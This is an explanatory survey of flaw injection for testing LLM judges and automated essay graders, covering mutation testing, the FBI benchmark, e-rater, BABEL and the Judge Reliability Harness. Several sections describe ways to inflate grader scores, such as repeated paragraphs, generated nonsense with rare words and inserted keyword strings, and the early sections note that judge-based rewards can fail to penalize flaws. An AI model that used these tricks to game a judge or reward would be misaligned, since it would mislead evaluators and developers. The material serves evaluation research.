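# Testing AI judges of open-ended arguments with deliberately planted flaws

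## How planted flaws test a judge of arguments

Flaw injection is a method for testing evaluators of writing. A researcher plants a known flaw in a text that seems sound and checks whether the evaluation changes. The evaluator is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An *LLM judge* is an LLM that gives a text a score, a verdict or a preference. A *critic*, which may be a model or a person, must also name the text's faults. Both now evaluate essays, research papers, software designs and other writing that has no answer key, so it is hard to tell a good judge from a bad one.

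### What depends on a judge's verdict

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the common ways of using a judge. In single-answer scoring, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a number, often with a short explanation. In a pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a *reference answer*, a known good answer to compare with the one it is scoring, though for many open-ended questions nobody has one. Any of these set-ups can include a *rubric*, a list of criteria a good answer should meet.

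Developers use a judge's verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to decide what to change in the next version, so a poor judge can cause the wrong model to rank first. Verdicts also affect training. When a model learns mathematics or programming, a calculator or compiler can check each answer, and training rewards the answers that pass. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that open-ended medical or scientific questions have no such check. For those questions, an LLM judge with a rubric can supply the reward.

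Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out how this works. For a question $x$, the rubric has $K$ criteria, each with a weight $w_k$. The judge reads the answer $o$ and returns a verdict $z_k$, true or false, on each criterion. The reward is

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{total weight of the criteria marked true}}{\text{total of all positive weights}}$$

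An answer with every merit on the list and none of the faults therefore earns 1. For example, a rubric might give weight 1 to "states a clear conclusion" and weight 3 to "supports it with true reasons". An answer with a clear conclusion and a false reason should then earn 1/4. If the judge overlooks the false reason, the answer earns 1, the same as a sound answer.

That tie affects training when the judge's scores are used as rewards. Zhang and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each question and trained it with GRPO, which makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. Two answers with equal rewards get an equal push, and if all eight tie, the model learns nothing from that group. So if the judge never catches a certain kind of flaw, the rewards won't discourage it.

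The method is also cheap, which helps explain its spread. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 steps. On prompts not used in training, the model's average score from that same judge rose from 0.756 to 0.795. A check with a different judge also showed an improvement but was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better answers and how much reflects the first judge's biases.

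### Why agreement with human raters is weak evidence

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing it with people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Several people rate each item in a test set, the researcher merges their ratings into a single "gold" label, and the judge's score is how often it matches those labels.

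This is reasonable where each item has one correct rating, but many items may not have one, because the criteria are vague or because careful raters disagree on principle. Part of the problem is the form that raters fill in. If a rater must answer yes or no to "Is this answer helpful?" and finds both replies defensible, the form records only the one they ticked, so two people who read the text in the same way can leave opposite labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The usual procedure selected a judge that did about a third worse than the one they chose after allowing for items with more than one reasonable rating.

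People may find it harder to agree on faults of reasoning or design than on toxicity, which is a fairly simple property. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) asked four trained annotators whether LLM judges' criticisms of software designs were justified, with two annotators on each criticism. The pairs gave the same label 65% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When human labels are this inconsistent, a judge that disagrees with them may well be right.

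High agreement with human raters can mislead too. In ordinary essays, polished prose and sound reasoning probably tend to occur together, so a judge that responds only to polish could match the raters most of the time. Instead of human ratings, Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three stronger models as their gold labels, which is practical but leaves open whether those models are right.

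### A worse copy is easier to define than a right score

Flaw injection avoids much of this difficulty because it only requires knowing that one version of an argument is worse than another. Even if nobody can say whether an essay deserves a 6 or an 8, it can be clear that the essay deserves a lower score once its main premise is deleted. Delcourt and colleagues point out that many software designs can fit one description, so the correct one is hard to define, but it is much easier to define a change that makes a given design worse. Because the researcher made the change, they also know where the flaw is.

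The original need not be perfect. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked a quarter of their original answers by hand and argued that the exact quality was not critical, since they cared only about the direction in which the score moved. But some flaws in the original matter. Delcourt and colleagues note that if a design already contains a superfluous part, deleting that part repairs the design, so a judge that lowers its score has made a mistake.

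### Mutation testing of software

The method comes from software engineering, where it is called mutation testing. Richard Lipton proposed it in a class paper in 1971. According to Offutt and Untch in *Mutation 2000*, the usual founding reference is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

Testing software poses a problem similar to testing judges. When a program passes all its tests, either the program is correct or the tests are too weak to expose what is wrong with it. Ideally, every incorrect program would fail at least one test. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, considered that standard impossible to meet except for very simple programs, and proposed a weaker one, which requires the tests to distinguish the program from a finite list of wrong versions based on the mistakes programmers are most likely to make.

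Each wrong version is a *mutant*, and the rule that produces it is a *mutation operator*. Jia and Harman give a small example in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*. A program contains the line `if (a > 0 && b > 0) return 1`, where `&&` means "and". The operator replaces `&&` with `||`, which means "or". With a = 1 and b = 1, both versions return 1, so this test does not distinguish them. With a = 1 and b = −1, only the mutant returns 1 at this line. The outputs differ, so the second test has *killed* the mutant. If the programmer had only the first test, the mutant would have *survived*, showing that a test was missing.

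Offutt and Untch explain that a test must meet three conditions to kill a mutant. It must make the program reach the altered line, that line must put the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state must carry through to the output, where the tester can observe it.

Some mutants survive every possible test. If an earlier line of the program always sets b equal to a, then "and" and "or" give the same result whatever the input. Such a version is an *equivalent mutant*: the text of the program has changed, but its behavior has not. No automatic procedure can find all equivalent mutants, because whether two programs behave alike is in general an undecidable question, so testers have to inspect many survivors by hand. DeMillo's measure of a test set, the mutation score, leaves the equivalent ones out:

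$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}$$

If 10 of 50 mutants are equivalent and the tests detect 30 of the other 40, the score is 30/40, or 75%. Each mutant normally contains one small change. DeMillo and colleagues justified this by the "coupling effect", the hypothesis that tests which expose simple errors also expose most of the complex ones. Whether mutants resemble real faults is a separate dispute.

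### From programs to prose

In a test of a judge, the original essay or paper, called the *base text*, takes the place of the program. A mutant is a copy of it with a planted flaw, and a mutation operator is an instruction such as "delete one premise" or "reverse the conclusion". The judge takes the place of the test set, so the experiment evaluates the judge, not the essay. A mutant dies if the judge catches the flaw and survives otherwise. The *detection rate*, the share of planted flaws that the judge catches, corresponds to the mutation score. An equivalent mutant is a changed text that is no worse than the original, so a good judge should not penalize it.

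The analogy is imperfect because an essay cannot be run like a program. A machine can compare two programs' outputs without judging their quality, but an essay's only output is its reader's reaction, and here the reader is the judge under test. The researcher therefore has to choose a *detection criterion*, which specifies which reactions count as catching the flaw.

The same judge can also return different verdicts on the same text, which is why Zhang and colleagues gave each case to the judge five times and measured how often the verdicts matched. A one-point drop in score after a single reading may be noise.

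It is also harder to tell whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. In software, a single input that produces different outputs proves that the two are not equivalent. In prose, somebody has to read the altered copy and decide whether it is worse, so the test still depends on human opinion, although this question is much easier than what score the essay deserves. Some cases are still difficult. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and classed 10 as borderline because the changes did little harm.

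Finally, tests of judges lack a safeguard that mutation testing has. Before a tester runs any mutants, the original program must pass all the tests, which rules out a test set that rejects everything. Without a similar check, a critic that lists thirty faults in every text will sometimes hit the planted one by luck. Researchers therefore use a control called a *neutral edit*, a change that should not affect quality, such as a paraphrase or a new layout. Neutral edits are designed to be harmless, whereas equivalent mutants are usually failed attempts to do damage. Doddapaneni and colleagues reused such failed attempts by moving planted errors that their annotators found harmless into the set of neutral edits. The *false-positive rate* can mean either how often a judge penalizes neutral edits or how often it reports faults that are not there, so researchers have to specify which one they are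 measuring.

### A cracked bridge

A three-sentence argument is enough to show the method at work. The base text is:

> The council's engineers have found a deep crack in a main girder of the bridge. A girder with such a crack can break under ordinary traffic. The council should therefore close the bridge until it has repaired the girder.

The neutral edit is a paraphrase: "Engineers working for the council have discovered that a crack runs deep into one of the bridge's main girders. Ordinary traffic can break a girder in that condition. So the council ought to shut the bridge until it has mended the girder."

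Two imaginary judges score each version from 1 to 10, without access to the other versions. All the scores are invented.

| Version | What changes | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base text | nothing | 8 | 8 |
| Neutral paraphrase | wording only | 8 | 6 |
| Missing premise | the second sentence is gone | 8 | 6 |
| False step | the second sentence becomes "Any girder with a crack in it breaks within a week." | 8 | 6 |
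| Reversed conclusion | the last sentence becomes "The council should therefore keep the bridge open while it repairs the girder." | 3 | 5 |

Without the neutral edit, Judge B would look far better than Judge A, because it lowered its score for all three flaws and Judge A did so for only one. But Judge B also took two points off the paraphrase, which has nothing wrong with it. It took off no more than that for the missing premise or the false step, so there is no reason to attribute those two drops to the flaws. Only the reversed conclusion scored lower than the paraphrase, by one point.

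Judge A's score of 8 for the argument with the missing premise may not be a mistake. Most readers know that a deeply cracked girder can break, and they will supply the missing sentence without noticing. The deletion is a real fault in an exercise on stating one's premises, but it is close to an equivalent mutant in a memo to engineers. If the researcher removes it from the list of planted flaws, Judge A's detection rate rises from one in three to one in two, even though the judge hasn't changed.

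Missing the false step is harder to excuse. The claim that any cracked girder breaks within a week is untrue, since a girder with a hairline crack can last longer. But the conclusion is still sensible, so a judge that mostly scores whether it agrees with the conclusion would give this version full marks. Scoring by agreement might also explain Judge A's one success. The judge may have given the reversed conclusion a 3 because it followed the reasoning and found that it pointed the other way, or because it marks down any text that recommends driving over a damaged bridge, whatever the reasons given. Finding out would require testing the judge on other arguments, including some with unwelcome but well-supported conclusions.

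### Four ways to count a catch

So far a catch has meant that the judge, rating the base text and the mutant separately, gives the mutant a lower score. This matches how judges grade essays one at a time, but it is coarse. A judge that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 has little room to register a small fault, and for a single mutant the noise in the scores can be as large as the flaw's effect.

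In a *pairwise choice*, the judge sees the original and the flawed text together, and it catches the flaw if it picks the original. The flaw is easier to find because the two texts differ in only one place. Judges can favor whichever text comes first, so Doddapaneni and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

Under the *flaw named* criterion, a critic lists the faults it finds, and it catches the planted flaw if that flaw is on the list. This criterion is the most demanding in one respect, because a judge can lower a score for the wrong reason but is unlikely to describe the planted flaw without having found it. A match is weaker evidence when the list is very long, because a long list could include the flaw by chance. A person or program must also decide whether a comment like "the evidence is thin here" describes the planted flaw or is only loosely related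 to it.

Finally, a study can test for a *shift in average reviews* by collecting many reviews of originals and many of mutants, then checking whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Averaging removes much of the noise, so it can reveal an effect too small to see in any one review. But it doesn't show whether the judge noticed a particular flaw, because a clear shift could come from a few severe penalties while most of the flaws went unnoticed.

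These results for Judge A, also invented, cover each mutant presented in all four ways. Suppose that each average comes from twenty reviews, and that averages for an unchanged text vary by about 0.2 between batches.

| Mutant | Score (base text: 8) | Choice, in both orders | Faults listed | Average review (base text: 7.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 8 | the original | none | 7.5 |
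| False step | 8 | the mutant | "no evidence that cracked girders break within a week" | 7.1 |
| Reversed conclusion | 3 | the original | "the reasons support closing the bridge" | 3.2 |

By lower score, Judge A catches one flaw in three. By each of the other criteria it catches two, though not always the same two. In the pairwise choice, it catches the missing premise because the fuller argument looks better when the two are side by side. It misses the false step because the bolder sentence makes the case for closure sound more urgent. When the test is whether it names the flaw, Judge A catches the false step but not the missing premise. The average scores agree with its list of faults, since they fall by 0.5 for the false step, which is more than chance would explain, and by only 0.1 for the missing premise, which is not.

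The false step is the odd case, because the judge described the fault correctly but left the score at 8. Doddapaneni and colleagues found this in real judges, whose explanations sometimes identified the planted error even though the score did not change. Zhang and colleagues measure something close to it by having a separate model check whether a judge's written critique supports its verdict. In the terms Offutt and Untch use for programs, the fault was reached and produced a wrong state, but that state did not affect the output.

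## Corrupted essays and automated essay graders

Researchers were testing essay-grading software with bad essays long before LLMs existed. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces the software to Ellis Page, who developed the first such program in the 1960s. Page accepted that a computer could not measure how well a student chose words. But it could count uncommon words, which students who choose words well probably use more often. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable feature that tends to accompany the quality being graded. A grader built on proxies works as long as they accompany that quality, so researchers can expose its weakness by writing an essay that has the proxies without the quality.

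### Essays written to fool e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. Before ETS adopted its e-rater program to score GRE essays, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001) invited people to trick it. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each question, they had to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and another it would score too low. E-rater and two trained readers then scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) include the team's summary of the results in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*.

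Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 scored above the readers' average. Six of those exceeded it by only half a point, but eight exceeded it by two points or more. Writers had less success in getting scores that were too low, managing it with 10 of 24 essays. The most effective method was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Essays with faulty logic also scored too high if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. These essays are the closest the study came to planted reasoning flaws, but the writers composed whole essays instead of adding flaws to sound ones, so there were no originals to compare them with.

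On ordinary GRE essays, the same team found that e-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's 93% of the time. On the trick essays, that rate fell to 65%, while the two human readers were still within one point of each other 92% of the time. So e-rater's high agreement with readers depended partly on ordinary students not writing this way. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays to a human reader.

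In 2014 Perelman, who had directed writing programs at MIT, went further and worked with three undergraduates to build the BABEL generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into fluent nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay includes the words "student is both inquisitive and tranquil." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Length seems to have helped, since 14 of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, which Perelman achieved by interleaving the paragraphs of two BABEL essays.

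ETS researchers responded with a filter that flags BABEL essays. According to Perelman, a long-standing opponent of machine grading, the updated e-rater still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores, and almost all of them received a 5 on one type of question. Although the filter could detect the generator's style, e-rater still rewarded the same features, and Perelman argued that coached students could exploit them by memorizing rare words and padding their essays.

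### Neural graders and shuffled sentences

Later graders were neural networks that learned from thousands of graded essays, so in principle they could pick up qualities that nobody knew how to count. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested four of them and one older program on essays and short answers by high-school students. The toolkit is in effect a set of mutation operators. Some add material, such as song lyrics, repeated sentences or false statements. Others delete the opening or the conclusion, shuffle the sentences, or damage the grammar. Most changes affected 10% to 25% of the text.

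Scores did not fall, and on average they rose, even when the added material was unrelated to the question and a quarter as long as the original essay. When the researchers cut the opening lines of one essay about censorship in libraries, two graders lowered its score by a point, two raised it by a point and one left it unchanged. Human raters took off about three or four points on a ten-point scale for the toolkit's changes. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they knew the original's score when they rated the damaged version, while the software graded without that score.

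*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) looked for the cause. It analyzed three neural graders with a technique that divides an essay's score among its words according to how much each contributed. The contributions depended almost entirely on which words appeared, rather than on their order. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the scores by 10%, 2% and 3% for the three graders. Almost half of the scores that changed went up, so even these small changes were not evidence that the graders had detected the shuffling. For one grader, deleting the 40% of words that contributed least changed the score by less than 1%.

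Adding false statements to essays did not lower their scores. One essay with a false claim added at the start went from 24, 18 and 21 out of 30 with the three graders to 25, 18 and 22. Two experienced raters compared damaged essays with the originals and agreed that the shuffled essays and those with false statements deserved lower scores.

The same graders also reacted strongly to changes that should have mattered little. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to answers to one question made one grader raise every score, by half the scale on average. A test that only damaged essays would not have revealed this weakness.

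### A grader built on GPT-5

LLM-based graders do better on at least some of these tests. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, March 2026) studies a grader that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models to score a test of personal and professional skills. Students read or watch a short scenario and write what they would do. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project clash over a strict schedule, and students explain how the friends could have planned better with the group. The LLM looks for particular features in the answer, such as a way to resolve the conflict, and a conventional statistical model turns these features into a score from 1 to 5.

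Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in several ways and had the system score them again.

| Version of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Random spelling errors, 30% of characters | 2.98 |
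| Random spelling errors, 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| Rewritten in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Rewritten in more complex language | 3.22 |
| Matched to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding had almost no effect on scores, even though restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer. Repeating the whole answer lowered scores by about 0.3 points. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier neural grader, whose scores the same trick had inflated, with an average change of 0.93 on a six-point scale. Spelling errors made little difference until they affected more than about 30% of characters, at which point the text is barely legible.

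Ignoring the spelling errors is correct here because the test is not meant to measure writing. In an English exam, the same errors would be flaws that a good grader should penalize. Whether an edit is neutral therefore depends on what the grader is supposed to measure as well as on the text.

Off-topic answers lost the most points. When an answer was paired with a question about a different skill, it received the lowest score 35% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the original pairings. Answers paired with another question on the same skill lost far fewer points. Walsh and Ivan take the gap as a sign that the system scores answers on different features depending on the question. It may also mean that a cooperative-sounding answer earns some points for collaboration even if it addresses the wrong situation.

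The study covers one system and very short answers, averaging 54 words, and both authors work for the company that administers the test. More fundamentally, all of the corruptions are gross, so a grader could handle every one of them well without checking whether an answer's reasons support its conclusion. The results show progress on the weaknesses of e-rater and its successors, but they provide little evidence about subtle faults of reasoning.

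### The Judge Reliability Harness

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, built a more general tool for testing judges, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The tool uses an LLM to generate altered versions of a set of texts, then measures how often a judge's scores match the expected ones. People can review the altered texts before the judge sees them. Most of the alterations are neutral edits, such as a new layout, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content. The tool also gives the judge unchanged copies to measure how much its scores vary on the same text.

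Only one test, *label flip*, is designed to damage ordinary written answers. An LLM rewrites an answer so that it clearly violates the scoring criteria or reverses the correct verdict, while keeping the topic and overall structure. A good judge should change its decision.

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on ten argumentative essays from PERSUADE, a collection of writing by American students in grades 6 to 12. They used four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each judge gave a score from 1 to 6, and only an exact match with the expected score counted as correct.

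| What the judges scored | Average accuracy | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5% | 20–70% |
| First layout change | 35% | 20–50% |
| Second layout change | 52.5% | 50–60% |
| Third layout change | 40% | 40% |
| Paraphrases | 60% | 50–70% |
| Longer versions | 42.5% | 20–60% |
| Shorter versions | 47.5% | 30–60% |
| New essays written to match each score | 68% | 58–77% |

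The paper's text gives a lower minimum for the paraphrases than the table above does, 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table follows the paper's detailed results, which list that 40% under a different set of texts, about misuse of AI.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording. The essay results only weakly support this, because the judges did about as badly on unchanged copies as on reformatted ones, and worse on unchanged copies than on paraphrased ones. The first layout change, which probably altered the blank lines between paragraphs, shows some sign of a real effect. The judges missed the expected score by 1.0 to 1.7 points on average after that change, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 for unchanged copies. Errors for the other two layout changes were mostly smaller than for unchanged copies.

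The sample is also only ten essays, so each essay changes the measured accuracy by ten percentage points. A judge that gets four right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Dev and colleagues did not run label flip on the essays, which is the more important gap for the question of planted flaws. They ran it on two sets of AI answers to potentially harmful requests, where the judges mostly give a yes-or-no verdict. Average accuracy was 50% on one set and 63% on the other. They may have left the essays out because an essay with a score of 4 has no obvious opposite.

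The nearest substitute was the test in the last row of the table, for which an LLM wrote new essays aimed at each score from 1 to 6. The judges' scores had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the intended scores. But an essay written to deserve a 2 can be worse than one written to deserve a 5 in many ways, including vocabulary and length, so a judge can tell them apart without noticing any particular fault in the argument.

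### Faults of reasoning in student essays

*Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on how LLMs grade reasoning in essays. It also used essays from PERSUADE, but without planted flaws. Trained coders rated 500 essays on six skills, including drawing conclusions, using counterarguments and avoiding logical fallacies, with up to five levels for each. The researchers then compared several LLM graders with the coders. The best was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that they had trained further (fine-tuned) on some of the rated essays.

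The model's overall agreement with the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, just above the 0.6 that the researchers had set as sufficient for people. On avoiding fallacies, its alpha was only 0.41, whereas the first group of coders had reached 0.79 among themselves. On strength of evidence, the model gave the same label as the coders 77% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.23. It had put every essay at a single level, the one where the coders had put 73% of them. A grader that gives every essay the same evidence score could never register a planted flaw in the evidence.

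Peczuh and colleagues examined three of the model's mistakes on the fallacy scale. The model rated an essay about exploring Venus one level too high because it gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed contradictions in the conclusion. A planted contradiction could test for this kind of failure, but this was only one essay, and the contradictions were the student's own. The other two ratings were too low because the model treated appeals to fairness or speculative claims as fallacies and gave too little credit for concrete evidence. Underrating was also more common overall. The two most frequent errors were both ratings one level too low, with 133 cases between them, while the most frequent error in the other direction had 46.

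These studies do not test whether an LLM grader notices a single break in the argument of an otherwise intact essay. The older studies came closest by cutting conclusions and inserting false statements, but the essays' arguments did not rely on those statements. None of the experiments described here removed a premise that the conclusion needed, or reversed the conclusion while leaving the reasons in place, and then compared the result with a harmless paraphrase.

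Student essays are hard to use for such a test. Only 2 of the 500 essays that Peczuh and colleagues studied reached the top level for avoiding fallacies, so most essays already have faults before any are planted. Adding a fallacy to an essay that already has several may not change the grade it deserves. The scores are also noisy. On unchanged copies, the harness's judges were off by up to about a point on average, which might be more than the penalty a missing premise deserves.

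## Errors planted in long-form answers

Student essays are hard to use as base texts because most already have faults. A capable language model can write cleaner texts on any topic and in any number. In June 2024 Doddapaneni and colleagues used model-written answers to build FBI, a set of altered answers that many later tests of judges have drawn on. The judges they tested are long out of date, but the detailed results still help distinguish judges that notice errors from judges that react to any change.

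### The FBI benchmark

The researchers collected 500 prompts, ranging from requests for time-management advice to mathematics problems, and had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo answer them. The same model then planted 22 kinds of errors in the answers, in four groups: long-form writing, factual accuracy, following instructions and reasoning. This produced 1,884 flawed answers, and another 516 answers with neutral edits bring the total to 2,400.

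Some of the mutation operators change only a word or a symbol. "Opposite fact" negates a statement, for example by turning "will have" into "won't have". "Wrong formula" might replace πr², the area of a circle, with 2πr, its circumference. Other operators rework a whole passage. "Chronology", for example, disturbs the order of events or logical steps. "Remove fact" deletes a fact that the answer needs, much like deleting a premise from an argument, and "final error" changes only the final result, much like swapping an argument's conclusion.

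GPT-4-Turbo sometimes planted the wrong kind of error, or described an error it had not made. Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the altered answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted an error only if they thought it should lower the answer's score. The neutral edits include the planted errors that the students found harmless and paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

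The benchmark tests judges in three set-ups, and what counts as a miss differs between them:

- **Single score.** The judge scores the original and the mutant separately. It misses the error if it does not give the mutant a lower score.
- **Pairwise choice.** The judge sees both texts, in both orders. It misses the error unless it picks the original both times, so a tie is a miss.
- **Reference answer.** The judge scores the mutant out of 10 with the original beside it, labeled as the reference answer. It misses the error only if it awards a perfect 10.

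GPT-4-Turbo, which had planted the errors, was also the main judge. It missed these shares of them:

| Set-up | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% |
| Score with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% |
| Score with explanation and rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% |
| Pairwise choice with explanation | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% |
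| Pairwise choice with detailed rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% |
| Score with reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% |

The low miss rates for reasoning are weak evidence of how well the judge would catch flaws in prose arguments. The operators in that group alter calculations, units, formulas and copied numbers, so the judge could catch most of the errors by redoing the calculation. Even here, with the plain prompt that asked for a score and an explanation, GPT-4-Turbo missed 44% of the errors that were only in the last line, compared with 14% to 23% of the other kinds.

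The miss rate for long-form answers also varied widely by type of error. With the same plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 10% of the errors that made an answer incoherent, but 75% of those that disturbed its order and 80% of the spelling mistakes. It also missed 64% of the factual errors made by deleting a necessary fact. With a rubric, it missed 68 of 69 such deletions and all 71 of the errors in order.

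GPT-4-Turbo often preferred the damaged answers in one category, "assumptions", which adds mistaken assumptions about what the user wants. When it compared these answers with the originals under the most detailed rules, it chose the damaged answer 65 times out of 81 and the original twice. The added assumptions may have made bad answers look thorough, or they may have made some answers more helpful than the students realized, in which case the judge was right.

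### Subtracting reactions to neutral edits

A simple way to correct these figures is to subtract the rate at which the judge reacts to neutral edits from its detection rate. A judge that reacts to neutral edits as often as to planted errors then scores zero, even if it appears to catch many errors.

| Judge and set-up | Long-form errors caught | Reaction to neutral edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
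| GPT-4-Turbo, score with explanation | 43% | 29% | 14 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a rubric | 15% | 4% | 11 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a reference answer | 74% | 37% | 37 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a reference answer | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference answer | 97% | 87% | 10 points |
| Prometheus 2, with a reference answer | 49% | 62% | −13 points |

The plain prompt catches almost three times as many long-form errors as the rubric in the raw figures, but most of that lead disappears after subtraction. The remaining three-point gap is well within sampling error, which is about six points either way for the plain prompt and four for the rubric.

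On reasoning errors, the plain prompt catches 75% and the rubric 67%, but the correction reverses their order, with differences of 46 points for the plain prompt and 63 for the rubric. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that adding criteria does not necessarily help a judge detect subtler errors. Their neutral edits support a different reading, that the rubric mainly made GPT-4-Turbo less likely to change its score, whether or not an edit introduced an error.

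A judge can seem good at catching flaws when it is only scoring harshly. Llama 3 70B had the lowest miss rate of any judge on long-form writing, just 3%, because it almost never gave a perfect score to anything. Doddapaneni and colleagues noticed this and checked its scores for answers with harmless edits, and it gave a 10 to only 13% of them. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, did even worse, giving perfect scores to a larger share of the flawed long-form answers than of those with harmless edits.

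Because Llama marks down 87% of neutral edits, the correction limits its difference to at most 13 points, and it reached 10. Llama may therefore have noticed many of the errors, but checking only whether the score is below 10 cannot show this. Comparing its average scores for mutants and neutral edits would be more informative.

A second problem is that the results for neutral edits are pooled over all four groups of tasks. Paraphrasing a long essay may disturb a score more than paraphrasing a short calculation. If GPT-4-Turbo reacted to 40% of neutral edits in long-form answers, instead of the pooled 29%, its 14-point difference would shrink to 3 points.

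The subtraction also works badly for pairwise choices, because the two rates measure different things. A judge catches an error only if it chooses the original in both orders. For a neutral edit, the correct verdict is a tie, so a judge that favors whichever text comes first appears to react to the edit even though it has no consistent preference.

### Errors noticed but not penalized

Doddapaneni and colleagues checked whether judges had mentioned errors in their explanations without lowering the score. For each planted error that had not lowered the score, they had another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, look for any mistake reported in the judge's explanation. With the plain prompt, it found a reported mistake for 36 of the 303 missed long-form errors. Counting these as caught would lower the miss rate from 57% to 51%. For reasoning, it found a reported mistake for 47 of the 124 missed errors.

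The effect was larger when the prompt told GPT-4-Turbo which quality to assess. On factual questions, that quality was whether the answer contained made-up content. The judge left its score unchanged for 356 of the 483 errors, though it reported a mistake in its explanation for 111 of those. The counts of reported mistakes may be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the explanations for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one.

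In two of the cases examined in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares newer LLM judges with expert graders of students' mathematics, the judge also identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The experts required certain steps, whereas the judge scored leniently when a solution seemed to be heading the right way. Better error detection would not fix this, because the fault is in how the judge turns errors into marks.

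Part of the problem may also lie in the last step, when the model produces a score. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of several open models and found that a model first computes a graded judgment, then converts it into the requested format, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a true-or-false label. The conversion is fragile, so the model's judgment can be better than its score suggests.

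### When the scale is too coarse

The rubric prompts in FBI used a scale from 1 to 3. To penalize a spelling mistake in an otherwise excellent answer, the judge had to lower the score from the top to the middle of the scale, which many teachers would refuse to do. The students who vetted the errors decided whether each one deserved a penalty, but not how large it should be. So a judge could agree with them entirely and still leave the score unchanged.

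A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a judge sees every flaw, forms an exact opinion of each answer's quality, and rounds it to the nearest allowed score. If the exact opinions are spread evenly and the flaw costs less than one step on the scale, then

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{\text{cost of the flaw}}{\text{distance between neighboring scores}}$$

Because scores are rounded to whole steps, a flaw worth 0.3 of a step would lower the score only 30% of the time, even if the judge always noticed it. Moving from a 1–3 scale to a 1–5 scale halves the distance between scores, so if rounding caused the misses, the detection rate should double. When Doddapaneni and colleagues made this change, detection improved only slightly. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the misses, unless the judge used only a small part of the wider scale.

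AI judges tend to use only part of the scoring scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their scores clustered near the top and varied from one run to the next. Most answers look good in isolation, so judges give them nearly the same score.

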